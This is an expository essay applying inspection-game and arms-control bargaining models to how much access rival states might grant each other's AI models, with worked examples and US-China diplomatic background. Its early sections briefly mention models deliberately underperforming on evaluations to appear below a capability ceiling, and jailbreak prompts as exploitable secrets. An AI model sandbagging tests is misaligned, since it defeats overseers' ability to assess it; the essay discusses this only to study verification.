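# Inspection Games and How Much Access to AI Models Rival States Would Concede

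## The problem: proving compliance without giving away secrets

An inspection game is a mathematical model of one party checking whether another keeps a rule it has reason to break. Researchers developed many of these models for arms control and nuclear safeguards, where inspectors count missiles or weigh uranium. Rival states that wanted to limit artificial intelligence would face the same kind of problem, with the added risk that inspections could give away secrets. An AI model is mostly information, so examining it closely can give an inspector nearly as much as stealing it would.

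Suppose two rival states agree that neither will build a model able to break into a power grid's control systems without human help. Neither trusts the other's word, so each asks to examine the other's models. Examiners who see too little could miss a forbidden model, but those who see a great deal may learn how to build a better model or how to attack the one they inspected. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both an inspecting state, which examines the other's models, and an inspected state, whose own models are examined. One of them, the leading state, usually has a more capable AI program than the other, the trailing state, so they stand to lose different things.

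In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the two roles Verifier and Prover. They describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, since a state has to be transparent to demonstrate compliance, but states believe that transparency makes them less secure. They regard this tradeoff as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

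### How deep an examiner can look

Access depth is how much an outside examiner may see of a model and do with it. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. Given some text, the model computes intermediate values, called activations, and then a probability for each possible next fragment of text. An examiner might see only the output text, some of the numbers computed along the way, or everything.

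Under black-box access, the examiner sends queries and reads outputs. To check the power-grid rule, the examiner could have the model attack a simulated control network and count how often it gets in. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tests measure the upper limit of a model's abilities better if the owner supplies a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, because it can show whether the model is unable to do a task, declining to do it, or underperforming. Even so, they think sampling outputs is too weak a method for high-confidence results.

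Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or limited fine-tuning, which means further training on examples the examiner chooses. For example, if a particular dangerous answer comes up once in ten thousand tries, an examiner who reads a thousand outputs will miss it about nine times in ten. An examiner who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear.

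White-box access gives an examiner a full view of a model's weights and internals. The examiner can train a copy of the model not to refuse requests and measure what it then does, or search the model's activations for signs of abilities that never appeared in its outputs. Examiners find more with internal access than with queries alone, and researchers have begun to measure how much more.

When the concern is secrecy, fine-tuning through an interface is better counted as grey-box access, although Charnock and colleagues class the ability to fine-tune as white-box. An examiner who submits training examples and gets back only the altered model's answers sees far less than one who holds the weights. The same reasoning applies to white-box tools generally, since an examiner can run some of them through an interface without receiving the weights.

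Besides depth of access, two states would haggle over time and information about the model (its training data, the developer's own test results, the details of its safeguards), which Charnock and colleagues treat as separate matters. Evaluators have often had little time even with companies they were on good terms with. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments in Charnock and colleagues' scheme run past twenty business days. A state could agree to white-box access and then make it nearly useless by limiting it to two days.

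### What an inspection gives away

The weights are the most obvious secret. Training a model near the state of the art is very expensive, but a state that can copy the weights gets the model for almost nothing, without paying to train it.

Training methods may be worth more in the long run, because they also help a rival build the next model. They can leak through documents about data and design, through grey-box access, and through people. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with grey-box access can work backwards from a model's probabilities to details of its size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. A rival state's inspectors would be working for the competitor from the start, and might well pass on know-how deliberately.

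Even black-box access exposes the true capability level. Suppose the agreed ceiling is 100 points on some test and the inspected state's best model scores 40. The inspecting state needed to know only that the score was under 100, but it now also knows how far under. That helps it judge how much of a lead it has and how hard it can push in the next negotiation.

The last kind of secret is weaknesses that an attacker could use, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards or blind spots in its classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers for danger). A company mostly worries that criminals will learn about these weaknesses. A state that uses the model in its armed forces or intelligence services, as Harack and colleagues assume states will, worries about the inspector itself learning about them.

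The secrecy cost of an inspection is what a state loses when the inspection reveals more than whether the state complies. One way to define this precisely is to imagine a second inspection that is equally long and burdensome but reports only "complies" or "violates". For a compliant state, the secrecy cost is how much worse off the real inspection leaves it than the imaginary one would. This excludes punishment for a violation and the inspection's demands on staff time, which Charnock and colleagues list separately as a strain on capacity.

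They think the leaks are manageable for companies, and suggest interfaces that withhold the weights, temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, escorts, on-site reading rooms, and non-disclosure agreements. Rival states could use the physical and technical measures if both trust the equipment. The legal measures would work less well between states, because a non-disclosure agreement depends on a court to enforce it, and no court can undo the leak once a great power has learned a training method.

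### The few terms of game theory that the problem needs

Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players are the parties choosing, here the two states. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting all gains and losses. If a state breaks the agreement and gets caught, its payoff would be the value of the forbidden model minus the harm from sanctions, the collapse of the agreement and the rival's own rush to build.

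An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Harack and colleagues compare states that cannot verify an agreement to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. Mutual cheating is therefore the equilibrium, even though both players would be better off if both kept the deal. Verification can help by changing the payoffs.

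Inspection games often have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Suppose inspections are a burden to the inspecting state, and cheating benefits its rival only when nobody inspects. If the state always inspects, the rival complies and the inspections seem unnecessary. If the state then stops, the rival cheats, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. The rival goes back to complying, and the cycle repeats. A mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with fixed odds, can be stable. For example, the state might inspect on three occasions out of ten, with no way for the rival to guess which. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's odds leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

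A state tempted to cheat has to consider the detection probability, the chance that a violation is found if one has taken place. The deterrence threshold is the lowest detection probability at which cheating is no longer worthwhile. Deeper access generally raises the detection probability, but it also exposes more of the inspected state's secrets. A state that is complying with the agreement may therefore refuse deep access, so a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. The two states can agree only if some level of access is deep enough to satisfy the inspecting state and shallow enough for the inspected state to accept.

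### Declared and undeclared models

The models discussed so far are declared models, which their owner admits to having. Inspectors check whether the file they receive is the model that the owner's engineers and agencies actually use, and whether it really stays below the ceiling or only appears to because its owner trained it to do badly in tests. Deeper access helps answer these questions, though perhaps less than one would hope.

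Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An inspecting state would presumably want something close to that level, since it cannot assume the goodwill that the lower levels rely on.

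An inspecting state could read every weight of every model its rival declared and still learn almost nothing about undeclared models. Satellites and intelligence services can show the broad outline of a state's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that these sources cannot reliably show in any detail what the chips are computing. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspecting only the biggest sites would not be enough.

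Their own proposal focuses on the chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. It calls for special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can run tests without exposing their contents. They estimate that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that states could do so after about five years of serious effort.

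The gap limits the value of deep access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that examiners would find a forbidden ability in a declared model 90 percent of the time and would discover an undeclared model 20 percent of the time. A state bent on cheating will train an undeclared model, provided that this isn't much more expensive, and will face a 20 percent chance of detection. Granting deeper access to raise the 90 percent to 99 would expose more secrets without making that state more likely to be caught.

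The two checks overlap a little. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole organisations rather than single models, including how a company allocates its computing power, what it runs internally and what its staff say in interviews. If a laboratory's chips ran for ten million hours in a year and its declared models account for only six million, auditors should ask what the other four million were used for. But a state could grant this access to records and people without exposing any model weights.

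### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China are the obvious pair for such an agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the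 technology, while the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

Examining each other's models doesn't seem to have been planned for the follow-up talks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account with ties to Chinese state television, listed the likely topics for November as a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, went further, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This may be the closest either government has publicly come to discussing model access, but exchanging test methods would help each state examine its own models without revealing anything about the other's.

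Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the same week, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times'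 *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

None of these accounts reports that either government has offered to let the other examine a model at any depth. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom The Straits Times quoted before the Shenzhen meeting, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Secrecy is an obstacle even to the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that reports a runaway AI agent to its rival may have to disclose what the agent was able to do.

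## How much checking deters cheating: the classical inspection models

Mathematicians took up inspection games in the early 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over a nuclear test ban. Seismometers pick up earthquakes as well as explosions, and inspectors could not visit the site of every tremor. Dresher worked out how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a series of such events, or over items coming off an assembly line under a limit on military production, in a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. Maschler let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection beforehand in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966).

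Much of the later work served the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history into three phases: test-ban studies until about 1968, then nuclear safeguards, and from about 1985 the more far-reaching treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Most of these models compare what a state expects from cheating with what it expects from keeping the rule.

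### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a state gains g if it breaks the rule undetected, loses b if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If inspectors catch a violation with probability D, the expected payoff from cheating is (1 − D)g − Db. Complying is at least as good as cheating when D is at least g/(g + b), the deterrence threshold. With g = 4 and b = 6, the threshold is 4/10, so the state has no expected gain from cheating if inspectors catch 40 percent of violations.

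Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition from the probability of missing a violation. The detection probability needed to deter a state depends only on the ratio of its gain from cheating undetected to its loss from being caught. If the two are equal, the state needs to face a detection probability of 50 percent, and if the gain is nine times the loss, 90 percent. A government that expected a secret AI model to settle its rivalry for good might put the gain at ninety-nine times the loss, and inspectors would then have to catch 99 violations in 100.

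Arms control officials have often objected that such calculations treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a likely cheat. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Why heavier penalties can leave the cheating rate unchanged

The threshold deters cheating only if the inspecting state carries out the inspections, and it is tempted to skip some because of their cost.

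The following example uses invented numbers and keeps g = 4 and b = 6. Each inspection lowers the inspecting state's payoff by 0.5 and has a 0.6 probability of detecting an existing violation. A missed violation lowers that state's payoff by 10, while a detected one lowers it by only 2 because the state can still respond. Each cell below gives the inspecting state's expected payoff first, then the inspected state's.

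| | Inspected state complies | Inspected state violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −0.5, 0 | −5.7, −2 |
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

The −2 is a 0.6 chance of losing 6 plus a 0.4 chance of gaining 4. The −5.7 is the cost of the inspection, plus a 0.6 chance of losing 2 and a 0.4 chance of losing 10.

In every cell, one of the two states would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is a mixed one. The quickest way to find it is what Rasmusen (2005) calls the payoff-equating method, which sets each state's probabilities so that the other is indifferent between its options. If the inspecting state inspects with probability p, a violation is worth −2p + 4(1 − p) to its rival, which equals zero at p = 2/3. Inspecting two-thirds of the time, with a 0.6 chance of detecting a violation each time, gives an overall detection probability of 0.4, which is the deterrence threshold.

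The violation rate follows from the inspecting state's payoffs. If there is a violation, an inspection has a 0.6 chance of reducing that state's loss from 10 to 2, an expected gain of 4.8. Inspecting also lowers its payoff by 0.5 whether or not there is a violation. For the two to balance, violations must happen with probability 0.5/4.8, or about 0.10.

If the penalty rises from 6 to 16, a violation that meets an inspection is worth −8 to the inspected state, and the probability of inspection that makes that state indifferent between violating and complying falls to 1/3. The heavier penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections, but the violation rate stays at 0.10 because the calculation that produced it doesn't include the penalty. If the inspected state did become more honest, the inspecting state would cut back its inspections until cheating was worthwhile again.

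The heavier penalty leaves the inspecting state's expected loss unchanged at 1.04. The state saves on inspections but loses the same amount because it misses 80 percent of violations instead of 60 percent. The result is odd enough that experimenters have tested it on people in laboratories.

With a penalty of 2, the threshold would be 4/6, or about 0.67. Even constant inspection can only reach 0.6, so the state would always cheat. Raising the penalty to 3 brings the threshold within reach and cuts the violation rate from 1 to 0.10, but raising it beyond 3 doesn't reduce violations further.

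The result also depends on who bears the cost of the penalty. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the transport association keeps the fines. A higher fine makes each check more profitable, so checking is worthwhile even with fewer fare dodgers. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine.

Heavier sanctions against a rival great power would probably increase violations, because they tend to hurt the state that imposes them. Suppose they start a trade war, so that the inspecting state loses 5 instead of 2 when it detects a violation. It then gains less from catching violations, so the equilibrium violation rate rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

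Cheaper or more accurate inspections do reduce cheating. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate. Raising an inspection's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the violation rate to about 0.07, and the inspecting state then needs to inspect only 44 percent of the time. Deeper access to a rival's models would presumably help in the same way.

### Dresher's game: one inspection, two periods

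A treaty usually allows a limited number of inspections, so using one now leaves one fewer for later. Dresher's simplest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspected state can cheat at most once and sees whether the inspectors have come. An inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period. The inspected state gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying, and the inspector loses whatever the inspected state gains.

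Let p be the probability that the inspector uses the inspection in the first period. If the state waits, then with probability p the second period has no inspection, and the state gains 1 by cheating. Otherwise the inspection is still to come, so the state complies and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth p. Cheating at once is worth −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 1/3, so the game is worth 1/3 to the state.

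The state's probability of cheating in the first period is also 1/3 in the solution from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016). Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives a 4/9 chance that the state cheats undetected, a 1/9 chance that it is caught, and a 4/9 chance that it complies throughout.

The inspector should inspect in the first period less than half the time, because an unused inspection protects the second period, and once it has been used the state can do as it likes. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, connect this with the maxim that a threat is more powerful than its execution. They also find a variant, with many possible violations, in which the inspector should use a single inspection at the first of twenty stages half the time.

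A few inspections deter less when they have to cover more periods. Under the same payoffs, von Stengel's general formula gives a year of twelve monthly periods a value to the violator of 0.85 if the inspector has one inspection, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six.

A state may also cheat in stages, for example by stealing enough material for a bomb in several thefts. Von Stengel lets the inspected state cheat several times, with a different reward each time, and finds that the inspector's best probability of inspecting in each period depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know whether the state has already cheated undetected, something it usually can't know. The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the state would have gained from it, and the game ends at the first detection.

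In the two-period game with general payoffs, a heavier penalty does not change the probability that the state cheats in the first period. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) shows that this probability depends only on the inspector's losses, as in the one-period game. A heavier penalty does help slightly in the second period, because less inspection is needed to deter the state in the first period and the inspector more often saves the inspection for the second.

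### Announcing the odds

An inspecting state can do much better if it can commit in advance to how often it will inspect. In the one-period example, suppose it makes a binding announcement that it will inspect with probability 2/3. Its rival is then indifferent between complying and cheating, and a slightly higher probability makes complying strictly better. The inspecting state's expected loss falls from 1.04 without the commitment to about 0.33, all of it from carrying out inspections. Its rival's payoff is zero in both cases.

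Penalties also become useful again. When b is 16, the inspecting state can announce an inspection probability of 1/3. This deters all cheating and reduces the state's expected loss to 0.17.

Maschler argued that only the inspector should get to announce its odds in advance, because the other side has already promised to comply and can hardly announce the odds that it will break its word. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. The announcement has to be credible, though, because once the inspected state is complying, every inspection looks like a waste. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with verifiable odds, which determines in each period whether inspectors go. Two rival states could run one jointly, or they could write the frequency of inspections into the treaty and fund it in advance, much as IAEA members already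 do for nuclear inspections.

In Dresher's game, commitment helps less. Maschler dropped the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain, because a detected violation is also bad for the inspector, since it means the agreement has failed to deter. If a detected violation costs the inspector half as much as a missed one, its expected loss is 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it. With commitment, the inspected state complies as long as the inspection is unused, but it cheats in the second period if the inspectors came in the first, which happens a third of the time.

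The fixed quota causes that remaining third. Suppose the treaty instead prescribes a coin toss in each period, with an inspection whenever it lands heads. The average is still one inspection over two periods, but the state now faces a detection probability of one half, its deterrence threshold, in each period. It can never wait for a safe one. However, inspectors will sometimes come twice, so a state worried about its secrets might well prefer the quota.

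### False alarms

The inspection models discussed so far assume that a state that complies is never wrongly accused, but real tests sometimes produce false positives. For example, an AI model that performs erratically might appear to be hiding an ability.

If a test raises a false alarm on a compliant state with probability α, and each false alarm lowers that state's payoff by f, then complying under inspection is worth −fα. The deterrence threshold rises to (g + fα)/(g + b), because a state has less reason to comply if it may be accused anyway. With g = 4, b = 6 and f = 5, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50.

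Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but then they miss more violations. For example, a test might have three settings. The lenient one catches 30 percent of violations with 1 percent false alarms, the middle one 55 percent with 5 percent, and the strict one 80 percent with 20 percent. The lenient setting fails to deter violations, but the other two succeed. Avenhaus shows that a state that always inspects and can credibly announce its setting should choose the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters, so here it should choose the middle setting. With twenty independent inspections a year, that setting would still produce at least one false alarm in 64 percent of years.

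Unless the inspecting state commits to its procedures in advance, some cheating persists, because false alarms also harm that state and make it reluctant to test a rival it expects to be honest. *Statistical criteria for sequential inspector-leadership games* (1992) extends the argument to repeated inspections and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedures in advance leads the inspected state to comply.

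Medical researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that safeguards inspectors cannot do this, because a false accusation against a state has serious consequences for both sides, which the choice of rate must take into account. Some of these models assume that a follow-up clears up every false alarm. That is plausible for a cask of uranium, which inspectors can measure again, but much less so for a suspicion that an AI model did badly on purpose, because a second test may be as ambiguous as the first.

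### Timing, frequency and depth

If inspectors take a year to discover a violation, the state may already have got what it wanted from it. Avenhaus models this by letting the violator's gain grow with time. In his model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation, and interim inspections can find it sooner. If a violation lasting the whole year would gain the state d, and the penalty on discovery is b, then without interim inspections the state complies only if b is greater than d.

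If a single interim inspection at midyear never misses, no violation can last more than six months, so the state complies if b is greater than half of d. If the state cannot tell whether the interim inspection has already happened, that threshold falls to about 0.37 times d. By the same arithmetic, the expected time to detection falls from six months to about 4.4, close to the four months that two visible inspections would give. Avenhaus and Krieger associate unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance. For AI, the closest equivalent might be a random check of data-centre records that the operator doesn't see.

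The inspector doesn't need to know the other side's payoffs exactly, which matters because Avenhaus and Krieger concede that analysts can often estimate them only roughly or not at all. If b is 0.6 times d, any visible inspection between late May and early August deters cheating. Avenhaus credits Kilgour with naming this range of successful plans the "cone of deterrence". The midyear inspection falls inside the range whenever a range exists, so the inspector can always choose it.

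Inspectors can make a few thorough visits or more frequent, lighter ones. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a store of spent nuclear fuel with 100 seals and three possible inspection dates in the year. To get the expected time to detection down to six months, inspectors can visit once and check 84 seals, twice and check 50 each time, or three times and check 46 each time. The single visit requires the least total work and travel. Inspectors of AI models would face a similar choice between one deep examination and several shallow ones, although the deep one might give away much more information.

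*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies two inspected parties and finds that whether to spread a limited effort or concentrate it depends on how detection improves with effort. Suppose examiners have two days for two laboratories. If one day at a laboratory finds a violation there half the time and a second day adds only 10 percentage points, they should spend a day at each. If one day finds it 10 percent of the time and two days 60 percent, they should pick one laboratory at random and stay both days. A violator at either one then faces a 30 percent chance of detection instead of 10 percent. If examining an AI model likewise finds little until the examiner has deep access, a few deep inspections at random could deter cheating better than shallow access everywhere.

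### How safeguards agencies set their goals

According to the IAEA's founding document for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections should detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time and deter it "by the risk of early detection". Planning inspections to meet this goal requires specifying what quantity is significant, how soon its diversion must be detected and with what probability.

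The IAEA bases its detection deadline on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. Avenhaus and Krieger report that this ranges from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. An AI agreement would need a similar deadline based on the response window, the time a state has to answer a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. If the response window were three months, annual inspections could find every violation but find some too late for a response. Conversion times rest on well-understood chemistry and metalworking, but there is no comparably settled basis for estimating a response window.

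In theory, the detection probability should come from each state's deterrence threshold. Avenhaus and Krieger write that in practice the IAEA fixes the probability of missing a violation, regardless of the number of inspections. It therefore doesn't have to declare how much each member would gain from a bomb, but it still makes an implicit judgement about that gain when it chooses the probability. A 50 percent chance of detection deters only states whose gain is smaller than their loss, while a 90 percent chance deters any state whose gain is less than nine times its loss.

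For a single state, choosing a detection probability is equivalent to making an assumption about its incentives. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that this equivalence no longer holds when an agency inspects several states with different incentives. They quote the American statistician Carl Bennett on administrators who tried to choose a detection probability anyway: "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem." Two AI rivals would each have only one state to inspect, but a leading and a trailing state would be unlikely to be equally tempted to cheat, so equal inspections could be too weak for one and more than the other requires.

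### The missing secrecy cost

In the one-period game, a state that complies gets a payoff of zero whether or not it is inspected. In all these models, inspections harm a compliant state only through false alarms and their consequences. Such a state would have no reason to resist more frequent or deeper inspections, as long as the tests were accurate.

The loss of secrets through inspection would change this, though it may have little effect on the decision to cheat. If an inspection exposes the same training methods whether or not the state is complying, the state loses the same amount either way, so the loss doesn't make cheating more or less attractive. The loss does matter when a state decides whether to accept inspections at all, a choice the classical models leave out. Later models of arms control include both the loss of secrets and the option to refuse inspections.

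The inspecting state's payoffs would change too. In the examples above, each inspection lowers its payoff by 0.5, which tempts it not to inspect. If its inspectors learned a rival's training methods, an inspection could raise its payoff overall. It would then inspect at every opportunity without having to commit to doing so, and its rival would have good reason to keep the inspectors out.

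## When inspection itself reveals secrets: the bargaining model of arms control

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a model of bargaining between two states in which inspections can reveal secrets and a state can refuse them. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would produce. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They argue that states refuse such access because the inspecting state could use what it learns against them.

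### Who moves, and what openness changes

Two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. The disputed stakes are worth 1 in each period, and a payoff that comes one period later is worth only a fraction δ of its value now. With δ = 0.9, the stakes are worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, over the whole future. In the basic model only one state can arm, and the other can inspect it. A period runs as follows:

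1. The inspecting state sees whether there is any sign that its rival tried to arm in the previous period.
2. It either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or proposes a division of this period's stakes.
3. The inspected state decides whether to open itself to inspection.
4. It accepts the proposal or rejects it, and a rejection also leads to conflict.
5. If it has accepted, it decides whether to invest in arming. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ.

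A successful attempt becomes public at once, but a failed one stays hidden unless the inspecting state detects it. The inspected state must pay again to retry. "Conflict" covers any costly response that preserves the inspecting state's relative power, including war, limited strikes, sanctions and its own military build-up.

Openness raises the detection probability, t. It also affects how the two states would fare in a conflict, since inspectors may find targets, recruit spies or discover weaknesses. Let X(t) and Y(t) be the values of conflict to the inspecting state and the inspected state when the detection probability is t. As openness increases, X rises or stays the same, and Y falls or stays the same. X₀ and Y₀ are the values when the inspected state is closed, and N is what that state would have once its arming succeeded.

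### What happens without a deal

Without a deal, the inspected state stays closed and arms whenever it can. Both states know about the arming even without inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain in their article's online appendix that the state stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, because a rival who knew its weaknesses would offer it less or attack. The inspecting state then either tolerates the arming or starts a conflict.

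In an example with invented numbers, δ = 0.9, k = 0.1, λ = 0.2, N = 9, X₀ = 5 and Y₀ = 3. Conflict destroys 2 of the 10 units at stake. If the inspecting state let its rival arm, the rival could expect about 5.43 even if it received nothing until it had armed. Arming costs would reduce the total to 9.64, leaving the inspecting state about 4.2. The inspecting state therefore prefers conflict, so without a deal it gets 5 and its rival gets 3.

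In a deal, the inspected state promises not to arm, and the inspecting state gives it a better share of the stakes than it would get otherwise. The deal ends if the inspecting state detects cheating. If satellites and spies detect enough, the states can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. In the example, they would have to catch a failed attempt to arm at least 43 percent of the time. Suppose instead that satellites and spies catch nothing, so any deal depends on openness.

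### The two requirements for an open deal

An open deal (one with inspections) must satisfy two inequalities. When the alternative to a deal is conflict and openness strengthens the inspecting state, as in the example, they take the following form.

The transparency requirement is that the inspected state must not gain by cheating in secret:

δ[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ[N − Y(t)] − k

Here S is 1/(1 − δ) − X(t) − Y(t), the value that conflict would destroy and a deal can save. It is also the largest reward for honesty that the inspecting state would be willing to offer. The left side multiplies S by the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeds or because it fails and inspectors detect the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat. It equals the chance that arming succeeds, multiplied by how much better success is than getting caught and punished, minus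 the cost of trying. The inequality requires that what the inspected state stands to lose by cheating be at least as large as this temptation.

The security requirement is that neither state must gain by openly abandoning the deal:

1 + δX(t) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)Y₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The total value of the stakes must be large enough to give each state at least what it could get by leaving the agreement. The inspecting state could start a conflict while its rival is open to inspection, which is worth X(t) to it. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. It would spend k, and in the next period it would have N if it succeeded in arming and Y₀ if it failed. By then, the states would already have divided the current period's stakes, which are worth 1.

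Suppose full openness, which makes detection certain, would shift 1 unit of conflict value from the inspected state to the inspecting state, and partial openness would shift a proportional amount. Then X(t) = 5 + t and Y(t) = 3 − t, while S stays at 2. The transparency requirement becomes 0.36 + 1.44t ≥ 0.98 + 0.18t, so t must be at least 0.49. The security requirement becomes 9.18 + 0.9t ≤ 10, so t can be at most 0.91. The states can make a deal at any level of openness between 0.49 and 0.91.

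The range narrows as inspections reveal more.

| Conflict value shifted by full openness | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating | Highest detection probability that is still secure | Can the states make a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | no limit | yes |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.91 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.61 | yes |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.46 | no |

No deal is possible once full openness would shift more than about 1.67 units. With a shift of 2, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also gives the inspecting state too much to exploit. The lower bound rises as well, because an inspecting state that expects to do better in a conflict demands a larger share of the stakes, which leaves less to reward its rival for complying.

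The level of access at which secrets leak also matters. Suppose full openness still shifts 2 units, but most of that shift comes with the deepest access, so that it is 2t² instead of 2t. Deals are then possible for detection probabilities between 0.49 and 0.67. For AI models, it is therefore important to know whether each step from black-box to white-box access adds more detection or more leakage.

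A more destructive conflict makes a deal easier. If conflict left the states with 4.5 and 2.5 instead of 5 and 3, a shift of 2 would no longer rule out a deal, and any detection probability from 0.29 to 0.91 would work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to artificial superintelligence would be self-defeating, concludes that controls on that technology can succeed without an optimal balance between transparency and security.

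### Why the inspecting state's temptation sets the upper limit

In the model, the upper limit on openness comes from what the inspecting state could do with the inspected state's secrets, not from how much the inspected state dislikes losing them. The security requirement contains X(t), which rises with openness, but not Y(t), the inspected state's prospects in a conflict while it is open.

With a detection probability of 0.7 and a full-openness shift of 1, the inspecting state could get 5.7 from a conflict, so it will keep the deal only if the deal is worth at least that much to it. The inspected state could get about 4.09 by expelling the inspectors and arming. Together they need 9.79 of the 10 units available, so some division can satisfy both. At a detection probability of 0.95, the inspecting state would need 5.95 and the total would be 10.04, so any division would leave at least one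 state better off abandoning the deal.

Game theorists call this a commitment problem. The inspecting state would like to promise not to exploit what it learns, because its rival would then accept deeper inspections and both would avoid conflict. But the promise isn't credible, because the inspecting state would gain by breaking it once it had the information. The rival foresees this and refuses the deeper inspections.

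Now suppose a leak would hurt the inspected state in a conflict without helping the inspecting state. There would be no upper limit on openness, and the lowest detection probability that deters cheating would be 0.43, the same as with no leak. The inspected state would have little to fear, because the inspecting state would still prefer the deal to a conflict. In AI negotiations, a state deciding how deep an inspection it can safely accept should therefore ask what its rival could do with each secret. The secret's commercial value, or the embarrassment its exposure would cause, may be a poor guide.

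### Why a deal is always possible when inspections leak nothing

Coe and Vaynman find that if openness does not affect either state's prospects in a conflict, some deal is always possible, even with imperfect detection. This holds even if the inspected state could arm quickly and decisively and its rival could respond only slowly.

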